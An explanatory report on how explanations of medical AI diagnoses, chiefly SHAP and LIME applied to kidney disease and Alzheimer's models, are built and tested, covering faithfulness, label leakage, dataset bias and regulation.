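# Can AI systems explain their diagnoses to clinicians, and how are such claims tested?

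## What a diagnostic model tells a clinician and what an explanation could add

A diagnostic model is a program that uses patient data to return a diagnosis or a probability of disease. Researchers have built such models for blood tests, scans, pathology slides and written records. Many are neural networks or large collections of decision trees, whose calculations have too many steps for anyone to follow by reading them. Developers therefore often attach an explanation to the output, which can be a ranked list of laboratory values, a heatmap (colour laid over a scan to mark the regions that influenced the output) or a paragraph of text. The field that builds these explanations is called explainable AI.

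This report uses two examples throughout. In both, a model gives the probability of a disease without giving a reason. The first model uses a panel of blood and urine results and gives a probability of 0.81 for chronic kidney disease. The second uses an MRI scan of the brain and gives a probability of 0.74 for Alzheimer's disease.

### What the number means

Both models learned from data on past patients, each with a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. For the kidney model, the label might be a doctor's entry in the record or the result of applying a rule to laboratory values. For the MRI model, it is usually the diagnosis that a memory clinic reached. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, so the model learns to predict the labels, including any mistakes in them.

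A probability of 0.81 should mean that about 81 of every 100 patients with that score have the disease. Statisticians call a model calibrated when this holds. A model calibrated in one hospital may not be calibrated in another. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists, Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and Aktas (2026) warn that the score shows how strongly a model favours an answer, and that a wrong answer can get a high score.

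Researchers judge the model as a whole with several measures. For example, in a test on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have kidney disease, a model might flag 80 of the 100 sick patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it does not flag, is 90%. Its accuracy, the share of all patients it classifies correctly, is 89%, slightly below the 90% that a program would score by labeling every patient healthy. Fewer than half of the 170 patients the model flags are sick.

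These figures depend on where the developers set the cut-off for a flag. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that a randomly picked sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly picked healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUC depends only on how the patients are ranked, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged.

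None of these measures shows what the model relied on. Durak and colleagues cite models for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, that relied on the chest drains doctors insert to treat it. Such a model can score well on a test set with many treated patients but fail on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis. The drain is a shortcut, a feature that often appears with the diagnosis in the training data but is not a sign of the disease.

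### How clinicians make these diagnoses without AI

Chronic kidney disease is defined mostly by numerical thresholds. The main measure is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), an estimate of kidney function that laboratories calculate mainly from blood creatinine, age and sex. A patient has the disease if the eGFR stays below 60 (in millilitres per minute, scaled to a standard body size) for at least three months. A patient with a higher eGFR also has it if signs of kidney damage last that long. The most common sign is albumin, a blood protein, in the urine at 30 milligrams or more per gram of creatinine. The three months matter because dehydration or a passing illness can lower the eGFR for a few days. One laboratory panel therefore can't establish the diagnosis, and a model that reads only one is partly predicting the results of the next.

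Alzheimer's disease has no such rule for the MRI scan. A clinician asks the patient and a relative about the decline, tests memory and thinking, and orders an MRI. The scan is partly to look for other causes, such as strokes or a tumour, and partly to see whether the brain has shrunk in a typical pattern, notably in the hippocampus, a region that memory depends on. Biomarkers can add evidence of the disease process itself. PET scans show deposits of the proteins amyloid and tau, and tests of spinal fluid, and more recently of blood, measure related proteins. Mild cognitive impairment lies between normal ageing and dementia. Tests show more decline than age would explain, but the person still manages daily life. Some of these people go on to develop dementia, while others stay as they are or improve. Telling these groups apart early is harder than telling healthy people from people with dementia,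 and more useful to a clinician.

Parkinson's disease is the other neurodegenerative disease for which researchers often build such models. Neurologists diagnose it from a patient's movement, looking for slowness together with stiffness or a tremor at rest. In doubtful cases, a dopamine transporter scan shows whether the patient has lost the nerve endings that release dopamine. The scan helps distinguish Parkinson's disease from essential tremor, but not from several rarer diseases that destroy the same nerve endings.

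### Two questions in one "why"

A clinician who asks why the kidney model gave a score of 0.81 may want to know how the model produced that number, or why the patient has kidney disease. An answer to the first question describes which inputs raised the score and how the program combined them, and it can be correct even if the patient is healthy. The second question is about the patient's body, and its answer, such as twenty years of diabetes, doesn't depend on the model.

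High creatinine can explain why a model predicted kidney failure, but not why the patient's kidneys are failing. Healthy kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood, so its level rises because the kidneys are failing. Similarly, a shrunken hippocampus may have influenced the MRI model's output, but it is a result of Alzheimer's disease. A chest drain can also explain why a model detected a pneumothorax, but it doesn't explain why the lung collapsed, since doctors insert the drain to treat the collapse.

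Explanation methods of the kind described here address the first question. It is easy to treat their answers as answers to the second, and some hopes for the field depend on doing so. In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) give three reasons for wanting explanations, including discovering medical knowledge by examining what a model has learned. An explanation can suggest a hypothesis about a disease, but testing the hypothesis still takes evidence from patients.

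### One prediction or the whole model

An explanation can also be local, accounting for one prediction, or global, accounting for the model's behaviour in general. Across ten thousand patients, eGFR may have the most influence on the kidney model's predictions, while for one patient with a normal eGFR, the albumin result may account for nearly all of the prediction. A clinician seeing that patient needs the local explanation, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the model has more use for the global one. Markus and colleagues note that people can apply a global explanation to a single case, but with a loss of accuracy.

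Developers can also choose whether to explain a model afterwards or build one that clinicians can read. A readable model might be a short table of points for age, eGFR and urine albumin, where the clinician can redo the sum to see how the model produced its score. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, usually SHAP or LIME for laboratory values, applied to a finished model whose workings the user cannot read. Markus and colleagues describe the faithfulness of a readable model as guaranteed by design, but a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model.

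The usual argument for post-hoc explanation is that readable models predict less well. Markus and colleagues say that this trade-off occurs sometimes. Durak and colleagues describe it as increasingly contested, and see a strong argument for readable models wherever their performance is comparable. A readable model is a realistic option when the data are a dozen laboratory values, but much less so for the hundreds of thousands of points in an MRI scan, because a neurologist would learn very little from even a simple weighted sum of all those points.

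### Who asks for explanations

When researchers ask, clinicians say they want AI to explain its diagnoses. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 people about AI for chest X-rays; 88% agreed that explaining the diagnosis is important, and 64% agreed strongly. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the sample was small, 15% of respondents were medical students, and most described themselves as very open to new technology. The reasons for wanting explanations are more convincing. Markus and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians wanted to see which features a model had used so they could check that those features were appropriate, and add that clinicians have to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients.

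In 2016 the US Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the agency's current reading of the exclusion. One of its four conditions is that the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software must not analyse medical images, so the MRI model remains a device however well its output is explained. The kidney model could be excluded if it meets the other conditions, because the FDA counts a single laboratory result as ordinary medical information. For the independent review, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, what data they used,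 and how the logic applies to the patient. This account is broader than a ranked list of inputs, but the inputs still matter. In one of the FDA's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the independent-review condition partly because the clinician cannot learn which key variables influenced the recommendation.

The European Union's AI Act is more direct, but most of its relevant provisions do not apply yet. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices. Article 86, as reproduced in the law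 firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, gives people affected by a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the decision's main elements. The amending regulation appears to leave this article's start date at 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But the article covers only Annex III systems, and Durak and colleagues conclude that it does not reach medical devices, so a patient whose scan went through the MRI model could not rely on it.

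### Four claims about an explanation

Neither the FDA guidance nor the AI Act prescribes a particular method of explanation, and researchers have rarely measured how good their explanations are. Durak and colleagues cite a systematic review of radiology studies in which 179 included some form of explanation but only one formally measured its quality. Quality is hard to measure partly because calling an explanation "good" can mean at least four different claims.

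*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what determined the model's output, and testing it requires experimenting on the model. Markus and colleagues call it fidelity and divide it into soundness (the explanation is true of the model) and completeness (it contains enough information to work out the output). A list of the top three laboratory values may be sound but far from complete.

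*Plausibility* is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person with medical knowledge. Clinicians can judge it by looking at the explanation, but they cannot judge faithfulness that way. Durak and colleagues worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, because clinicians cannot tell them apart from faithful ones by inspection.

*Stability* is how little an explanation changes when someone reruns the method, retrains the model or makes a trivial change to the input. Testing it requires only repeating the process and comparing the explanations.

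*Usefulness* is how much an explanation improves clinicians' decisions beyond what the prediction alone does. To test it, an experiment should compare clinicians who see the prediction and the explanation with clinicians who see only the prediction. A comparison with clinicians who have no AI would not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

An explanation can have any one of these properties and lack the other three. Suppose the kidney model gives a score of 0.81 to a healthy man of 58 who wants to donate a kidney to his sister. His eGFR on one sample is 62, a little low because he is muscular and muscle produces creatinine, and his urine albumin is normal. The model scored him high because his sample came from the kidney clinic, like most samples from kidney patients in its training data. A clinician who sees only the score records chronic kidney disease and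 turns him down as a donor. The clinician could instead see the score with an explanation, and we consider four versions of that explanation here.

The first explanation reads "LOC_14", the database's code for the kidney clinic. It is faithful but not plausible, because the place where a nurse draws blood is not a sign of disease. It is also unstable. When the developers retrain the model from a different random start, the new version relies on the hour of the sample instead, so a faithful explanation has to change too. The explanation is not useful either, because the clinician doesn't know what the code means and turns the man down anyway.

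The second explanation names eGFR and creatinine on one run, and albumin and blood pressure on the next. Any nephrologist would find either list plausible, but the model used none of these inputs to reach its high score. The clinician makes the same mistake as before, with more confidence.

The third explanation is always blood sodium, for every patient and no matter how often anyone reruns the method or retrains the model. It is perfectly stable, but it describes nothing in the model and makes no medical sense, and the clinician soon learns to skip it.

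The fourth explanation gives blood sodium as the reason on one run and the patient's postcode on the next, though the model relied on neither. The clinician finds these reasons so odd that she distrusts the model's number, repeats the tests with a marker that does not depend on muscle, and finds that both kidneys are healthy. The explanation was useful in this case because it improved the decision, but that was luck. The same nonsense attached to a correct prediction might have led her to dismiss a sick patient. Only a count over many patients, including some the model gets right and some it gets wrong, could show whether such an explanation helps on balance.

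## How Shapley values and LIME explain a kidney disease prediction

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) both give each laboratory value an attribution, a number for how much it contributed to a prediction. In their general form, both methods only require running the model repeatedly on altered inputs.

### Sharing out a prediction

SHAP uses a rule from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members according to what each contributed. In SHAP, the members are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between this patient's prediction and the model's average prediction.

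An invented kidney model has two inputs, creatinine and haemoglobin. Haemoglobin carries oxygen in the blood, and it tends to fall in kidney disease because damaged kidneys make less of the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. Without either value, the model estimates a patient's risk of kidney disease at 0.10. The estimate is 0.50 with her creatinine alone, 0.20 with her haemoglobin alone, and 0.80 with both. Together the two inputs raise the estimate by 0.70, and the problem is how to split that rise between them.

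The amount each input adds to the prediction depends on the order in which the inputs are added. If creatinine comes first, it adds 0.40 and haemoglobin then adds 0.30. If haemoglobin comes first, it adds 0.10 and creatinine then adds 0.60. Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders. Creatinine gets 0.50, the average of 0.40 and 0.60, and haemoglobin gets 0.20, the average of 0.30 and 0.10. The two attributions add up to 0.70.

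For any number of inputs, the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here F is the full set of inputs, S is any group of them that leaves out input i, and v(S) is the prediction from the values in S alone. The term in square brackets is the change in the prediction when i joins the group. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs, every fraction is one half. With 20 inputs there are about a million groups, so software either estimates the sum from a sample of them or uses a faster method designed for one type of model, such as decision trees.

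*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of attributions, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The attributions plus the average prediction equal the prediction for this patient. A missing input gets an attribution of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's attribution doesn't fall. But the proof takes v(S) as given, so it doesn't establish how to get a prediction from a model when some of its inputs are unknown. Most of the difficulties with SHAP come from that step.

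### What a copy of creatinine does to the result

Suppose the developers add eGFR to the same model. Because eGFR depends so heavily on creatinine, treat it here as an exact copy. Anyone who knows one of the two then knows the other. eGFR alone also gives a risk of 0.50, and whichever of the pair comes second adds nothing. Three inputs can come in six orders:

| Order | Creatinine | eGFR | Haemoglobin |
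|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, eGFR, haemoglobin | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Creatinine, haemoglobin, eGFR | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 |
| eGFR, creatinine, haemoglobin | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| eGFR, haemoglobin, creatinine | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Haemoglobin, creatinine, eGFR | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Haemoglobin, eGFR, creatinine | 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.233 |

The prediction is still 0.80 and there is no new information about the patient, but creatinine's attribution has dropped from 0.50 to 0.233, the same as haemoglobin's. Even together, creatinine and eGFR get only 0.467, less than creatinine had on its own. Haemoglobin's attribution has risen slightly because haemoglobin adds more when it comes after a measure of kidney function, which now happens in four orders out of six instead of one out of two. With a third copy, such as the same creatinine result in different units, each copy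 would get 0.15 and haemoglobin would have the largest attribution, 0.25.

A clinician who saw three equal bars would conclude that haemoglobin mattered as much to this prediction as kidney function did, and might start by looking for a cause of anaemia. She might also count three separate pieces of evidence when there are two. The ranking changed only because the developers gave the same measurement more than one column.

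Partial overlap has a similar effect. *MinShap* (2026) describes a chain of three measurements in which the first influences the second, the second influences the third, and only the third directly influences the outcome. Once the third is known, the first two add no information about the outcome. If Shapley values divide the explained variation in the outcome among the measurements, the first still gets a ninth of the credit and the second more than a quarter. A positive attribution therefore doesn't show that a model needs the input.

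### Filling in the unknown values

Most models cannot run without a haemoglobin value, so SHAP has to fill one in. Lundberg and Lee define the prediction from creatinine alone as the model's average output for patients with the same creatinine level as this patient. Few datasets contain enough such patients, so the software often approximates this average. It keeps the patient's creatinine value, substitutes the haemoglobin value of someone in a background sample, and runs the model. It repeats this for everyone in the sample, perhaps 100 people, and averages the outputs.

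The attributions therefore depend on who is in the background sample. According to Lundberg and Lee, if a model is a weighted sum of its inputs and the inputs are treated as independent, each input's attribution is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the background average. Suppose a model adds 0.002 to the risk for each micromole of creatinine per litre, and the patient's creatinine is 130. Against a sample from general practice with an average of 70, creatinine gets +0.12. Against a sample from a kidney clinic with an average of 180, it gets −0.10. The first sample is mostly people with healthy kidneys, and most people in the second are sicker than the patient. Both numbers are correct, but a clinician can't interpret either without knowing the comparison group.

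The shortcut also treats the inputs as unrelated, which is false of creatinine and eGFR. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) notes that this assumption is standard in practical methods such as KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model. Shapley values are called interventional when they are calculated by copying in values regardless of what is known about the patient. Conditional Shapley values, as in the table above, use only values that fit the known ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the two can differ widely when inputs are correlated, as they usually are.

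*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows the difference between interventional and conditional calculations with a model that has two yes/no inputs and returns the first. The second input often agrees with the first, but the model ignores it. Suppose the inputs agree in nine out of ten patients, "yes" and "no" are equally common for each input, and this patient has "yes" for both. The model outputs 1, which is 0.5 above its average. The interventional calculation gives all 0.5 to the first input and zero to the second. The conditional calculation gives 0.3 to the first and 0.2 to the second, because knowing that the second input is "yes" makes a "yes" on the first more likely. Similarly, if the kidney model ignored its eGFR column, an interventional calculation would give eGFR zero.

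That seems to favour the interventional version, but copying values between patients produces combinations that no real patient has, such as the creatinine of someone on dialysis with the eGFR of a healthy twenty-year-old. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots the points at which this calculation runs a model with two correlated inputs, and some of them lie well outside the training data. The model's outputs at those points can be almost anything, but they are still included in the average.

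Specialists disagree about which version to use, and the uniqueness proof cannot settle the matter because it applies to both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, who recommend the interventional version for nearly every purpose, and Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer the conditional version for risk management. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and this seems right for medicine. A hospital needs the interventional version to find out whether a model uses the code of the clinic where a nurse drew the blood. A researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about kidney disease is better off with the conditional version.

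*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that dividing a total among the inputs does not match what people want from an explanation, and advises against Shapley values outside narrow settings where their meaning is clear. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can give credit to an input that is irrelevant to a prediction and none to one that is relevant. It proves that this happens for some functions, but doesn't show how often it happens in kidney models trained on real patients.

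### How LIME fits a simple model around one patient

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME a year before SHAP appeared. A model may be too complicated to describe as a whole, but its predictions for patients very similar to this one may be close to a simple weighted sum. LIME estimates that sum in four steps.

1. Perturb. The software makes many altered copies of the patient's record, for example 5,000, each with some of the values changed.
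2. Query. It runs the kidney model on every copy and stores the outputs.
3. Weight. It gives each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the real patient.
4. Fit. It finds the weighted sum of a few inputs that best reproduces the stored outputs, with the closest copies counting most. The coefficients of this sum are the explanation.

Written as a formula, LIME chooses the explanation

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z)-g(z')\bigr]^2$$

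where f is the kidney model, g is a candidate simple model from the set G, z is an altered copy of the patient x, and z′ is a simplified version of that copy. The term 𝓛 measures how badly g reproduces f near the patient. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity, which in practice limits the number of inputs in the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues set the closeness weight π to exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the patient and σ is a width that the user chooses. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and a copy twice as far away has a weight of only 0.02. For laboratory values, z′ often records just whether a value stays in the same range as the patient's, so a line of the explanation may read "haemoglobin at or below 11.20".

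LIME's coefficients can depend heavily on the width. For example, a model might give a risk of 0.10 for any creatinine up to 100, rising steadily to 0.80 at 150 and staying at 0.80 above that. For a patient with a creatinine of 200, a version of LIME that fits slopes to the raw values and uses a narrow width would include only copies with a risk of 0.80, so creatinine would get a coefficient of about zero. With a wide width, the copies would include some with a creatinine of 90, and the coefficient would be positive. SHAP with a background of healthy people would give creatinine a large share, because it compares this patient with them. LIME and SHAP can therefore both be right when LIME indicates that small changes in creatinine would not matter here and SHAP indicates that creatinine is why the score is high.

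Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's weighted fit produces Shapley values if the complexity penalty is zero and a particular formula replaces the closeness weight. KernelSHAP calculates Shapley values this way. The formula gives the most weight to copies that keep almost all of the patient's values or almost none, because they show a single input's effect most directly. With LIME's own settings, the coefficients may not add up to the prediction.

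Ribeiro and colleagues say that when a model is highly irregular even close to the patient, there may be no simple sum that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits and showing the user the result. Because the software draws the copies at random, a second run may give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies further sources of uncertainty in the procedure.

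The best example in the paper that introduced LIME is a program that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones. It was right 94% of the time on test data, but LIME showed that for one post it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were atheist. Anyone who saw this would know that the program was relying on a quirk of the training data. The explanation worked because the fault was easy to recognise. Faults are harder to recognise when a model relies on a plausible laboratory value for a bad reason.

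### Two studies of the same hospital patients

*Investigation on explainable machine learning models to predict chronic kidney diseases* (Ghosh and Khandoker, 2024) applied both methods to a model built with data from 491 patients of Tawam Hospital in the United Arab Emirates. Every patient had an eGFR of at least 60 at a first visit in 2008. By June 2017, 56 of them had had an eGFR below 60 for three months or more. The model therefore predicts which patients will later develop reduced kidney function, rather than diagnosing current disease.

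The best of the five models was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. It had an accuracy of 93.3% and an AUC of 0.969, but labelling every patient as free of disease would already give an accuracy of 88.6%. The reported figures also look too good for these patients, probably because the test data included invented ones. Few patients went on to develop the disease, so the researchers used SMOTE, a technique that creates additional patients by blending the records of real ones. The reported F-score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who are truly ill, is 0.93. Given the reported sensitivity and specificity, one would expect that score if half of the test patients were ill. At the real rate of 11%, it would be about 0.79.

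SHAP ranked creatinine first, then HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) and then age. Ghosh and Khandoker checked this ranking against medical knowledge. It is plausible by that standard, because creatinine is a marker of kidney function, high blood sugar damages the kidneys, and kidney function declines with age. They did not test whether the explanation was faithful or stable, or whether it helped clinicians, although they note in their introduction a lack of studies on how dependable these methods are for kidney disease.

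Chouit, Rachdi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction*, analysed the same 491 patients, also with XGBoost, SMOTE, SHAP and LIME. Their top three inputs were eGFR, HbA1c and cholesterol. Creatinine and age, which are both used to calculate eGFR, had dropped out of the top three. The copied-creatinine example would lead us to expect this, but it isn't proof, because the two teams used different settings and it is unclear whether the earlier model had eGFR as an input. Ghosh and Khandoker list eGFR among the variables but omit it from their table of patient characteristics. Neither team names the background sample for its SHAP values. Still, clinicians who read only one of the articles would get a different idea of what predicts kidney disease in this hospital depending on which one they read.

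Chouit and colleagues kept the invented patients out of the test data, and their results are much lower, with a sensitivity of 60.5% and an accuracy of 88.4%. Even these results should be read with caution, because they capped reported accuracy and AUC at 0.95, considering higher values unrealistic, and added noise to performance estimates that varied suspiciously little.

They also used a public dataset of 400 patients, 250 of them with kidney disease, from a repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). The top inputs for these data were the specific gravity of the urine (a measure of how concentrated it is), haemoglobin and creatinine. According to the article's table of settings, the chosen XGBoost model had 20 trees with a single split each. Each tree therefore used only one input, so they could have printed the whole model as a short table of points, with little need for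 SHAP or LIME.

For one patient from Tawam, LIME gave the most weight to an eGFR above 101.63, and SHAP ranked eGFR first across all patients. The researchers take this agreement as confirmation that the model is reliable. But both methods describe the same model, so if it had learned something false about kidney disease, two accurate descriptions of it would both include the error. Agreement is weak evidence even that the explanations are faithful to the model, because methods that share an assumption, such as the independence of inputs, can be wrong in the same way.

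Other recent kidney studies use much the same tests of explanations. Qureshi, Azad and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Explainable Precision Nephrology*, used mainly urine tests from 382 patients in the Buner district of Pakistan. Their best model classified each patient by the most similar patients in the training data, with an accuracy of 94.7%. SHAP ranked albumin, pus cells and blood in the urine highest, and the researchers took this ranking's agreement with medical literature and with simple correlations in their data as support. A list of the similar patients would have explained this kind of model more directly, and a clinician could have checked it against those patients' records. Rezk, Alshathri and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction in Medical IoT*, also applied SHAP and LIME, to models with a claimed accuracy of up to 99.99%. Accuracy that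 high is a reason to suspect label leakage, where the inputs contain information that doctors used to assign the diagnosis.

### Reading a waterfall plot

SHAP software usually displays one patient's attributions as a waterfall plot. The plot starts from the base value, which is the average prediction over the background sample. Each input has a bar, red if it raises the prediction and blue if it lowers it. Each bar begins where the previous one ended, and the last bar ends at the patient's prediction. For the invented model with two inputs, the plot would start at 0.10, rise by 0.20 for haemoglobin to 0.30, and then by 0.50 for creatinine to 0.80. The largest bar is normally at the top and the base value at the bottom, so the reader reads the plot from bottom to top.

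Ghosh and Khandoker print such plots for two women. Patient 68 was 61, and her kidney function later declined. The model gave her a 0.78 probability of kidney disease. HbA1c raised the prediction most, and her sex, cholesterol, age, creatinine and use of a blood-pressure drug also raised it. Patient 1, who was 64 and did not develop the disease, had a probability of 0.05. Her age and systolic blood pressure raised the prediction, but creatinine and HbA1c lowered it by more.

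Readers should check the unit before comparing bars. For tree models, the software often works in log-odds, where equal steps can change the probability by different amounts. Adding one unit raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises a probability of 0.90 only to 0.96.

The base value also depends on whether the developers balanced their data with synthetic patients. If half of the training patients are ill, the average prediction over them will be near 0.5, although only 11% of the real patients at Tawam became ill. The bars then show how a patient differs from the artificially balanced population rather than from the real one.

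The final probability may also be wrong, and the plot doesn't show this. Chouit and colleagues measured calibration and found that the Tawam model's probabilities were off by 13 percentage points on average after balancing, compared with 3 before. The balanced model, which they went on to explain, had a slightly worse Brier score (a standard measure of error in probabilities) than assigning every patient the same 11% risk. A waterfall plot can fully account for a predicted 0.78 even when the patient's actual risk is far lower. The figure for patient 68 is also uncertain, since Ghosh and Khandoker's LIME plot shows 86% for her and they do not explain the difference.

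### Causes and treatments

An attribution does not show what caused the disease or what to treat. For patient 68, one of the bars that raised her predicted risk was for taking an ACE inhibitor or an angiotensin receptor blocker, two related types of drug that lower blood pressure and slow kidney damage in many patients. Doctors prescribe them to people whose kidneys are already at risk. At Tawam, 77% of the patients who later developed kidney disease were taking one, compared with 40% of the others, so the model learned to associate the prescription with higher risk. That is reasonable for prediction, but a clinician who took the bar as advice and stopped the drug would lower the patient's score while possibly speeding up the damage to her kidneys.

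Cholesterol could mislead in a similar way, by making high levels seem to protect the kidneys. Patients who later developed kidney disease had lower cholesterol on average (4.54 millimoles per litre, compared with 5.03 in other patients), but this is more likely because more of them took drugs for abnormal blood fats (79% compared with 52%).

The word "interventional" adds to the risk of confusion. An interventional Shapley value is calculated by changing one number in the model's input while the others stay fixed, which is not how a patient's body works. A blood transfusion would raise haemoglobin and could lower the predicted risk, but it would not make the kidneys healthier. HbA1c has the longest bar in patient 68's plot, but the good reasons to control her blood sugar come from trials that treated diabetes and measured the effect on patients' kidneys, rather than from the plot.

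## When an explanation repeats the definition of kidney disease

A nephrologist may notice when a plot counts a protective drug as a sign of risk, but a problem is harder to spot when every bar looks right. Suppose the kidney model gives a patient a probability of 0.97, and SHAP attributes nearly all of it to an eGFR of 38 and a urine albumin of 400. The nephrologist agrees with the ranking, since she would have looked at these two results first. But she has already read them, and if a repeat test three months later gives similar values, she can diagnose kidney disease without the model.

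### How the diagnosis gets into the inputs

Because eGFR and urine albumin largely define chronic kidney disease, they largely determine the labels that a model learns from. If they are also inputs, the model can get most labels right by learning the thresholds of 60 for eGFR and 30 for albumin. A faithful explanation of that model must rank eGFR and albumin highest, which any nephrologist will find plausible. The explanation is probably also stable, because the thresholds stay the same when the model is retrained. But it can't improve the nephrologist's decision, because it only highlights results that are already in the laboratory report.

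Using the tests that define kidney disease as model inputs is a direct form of label leakage. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that models with eGFR, creatinine or urine albumin among their inputs are "effectively reconstructing the diagnostic rule", and that their reported accuracy is almost always unusually high. It also describes a weaker leak through inputs that only correlate with those tests.

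*Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) sorts the usual inputs by their relation to the diagnosis. Creatinine is part of the definition because it is used to calculate eGFR. Anaemia, poor appetite and swollen feet are mostly consequences of established disease. Diabetes and high blood pressure can come before the diagnosis, so they are more informative about someone whose kidneys still work. A SHAP plot shows all of these inputs with the same kind of bar, so readers have to make the distinction themselves.

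Recognising existing disease can be worthwhile, for example when a hospital wants to find patients whose abnormal results nobody followed up. But the hospital could find many of them by searching its records for two eGFR results below 60 at least three months apart, and clinicians could understand that search without SHAP.

### Four hundred patients from Tamil Nadu

Many kidney models use one small public dataset, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Chronic Kidney Disease* (2015), which Chouit and colleagues used alongside the Tawam data. A hospital collected its 400 records over about two months. The 24 inputs include age, blood pressure, creatinine, urea, haemoglobin, a grade from 0 to 5 for albumin in the urine, and yes/no entries for diabetes and swollen feet. They don't include eGFR or sex, but creatinine and age are enough for a rough estimate of eGFR.

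The donors' description does not cover how the hospital chose the 250 patients with kidney disease and the 150 people without it, or how doctors diagnosed the disease. Two months is too short to see whether an abnormal result lasts for three, so the doctors must have used earlier records or a looser standard. It is also unclear which hospital supplied the data. Brett, in *Chronic kidney disease dataset*, says it was "maybe" Apollo Reach in Karaikudi. Jawad, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on the Application of Explainable AI on Ensemble Models*, describe the 150 as healthy. They report contacting an Apollo hospital in Madurai several times with questions about the data, without success.

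If the 150 were healthy, the model only had to distinguish them from kidney patients. That is much easier than diagnosis in a clinic, where the doubtful cases are people with an eGFR near 60 who may be muscular, dehydrated or in the early stages of disease. Epidemiologists call the error from testing on such easy cases spectrum bias, and it is one reason to treat near-perfect accuracy as a warning. The diagnosis takes three months to confirm, so a model that is right 99% of the time from one set of results was probably given the answer among its inputs or tested on unusually easy patients.

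Removing the inputs that define kidney disease should show whether a model depends on them. *Risk Factor Analysis and Prediction of Chronic Kidney Disease Using Clinical Data* (2025) describes an XGBoost model trained on the UCI data without creatinine, urea or urine albumin. The model still had an AUC of 0.991 and an accuracy of 96.6%, or about four mistakes in the 119 patients set aside for testing (30% of the records). In the leakage-controlled evaluation that sorted the inputs, the researchers did the reverse and kept only defining inputs, using data with the same columns. Accuracy fell from about 99% with all the inputs to 84% with only creatinine and urea, and to 88% with only creatinine and albumin.

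In this dataset, the defining inputs are not enough to reach 99%, and a model can get close to it without them. These results don't fit the idea that models simply reconstruct the diagnostic rule. The two experiments used different models and test procedures, so small differences between their results mean little. Spectrum bias looks like a large part of the explanation. People with established kidney disease differ from healthy people in many ways, and a model can use whichever of these differences the developers leave in the inputs.

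Without creatinine, urea and albumin, the explanations listed red blood cell count, high blood pressure, diabetes and appetite among the most influential inputs. According to the study's abstract, the results support early prediction of risk. Appetite's influence suggests the opposite, because people with kidney disease usually lose their appetite late. An explanation like this can help an auditor who checks when each sign appears in the disease, but an auditor who checks only whether each sign is related to kidney disease will approve the whole list.

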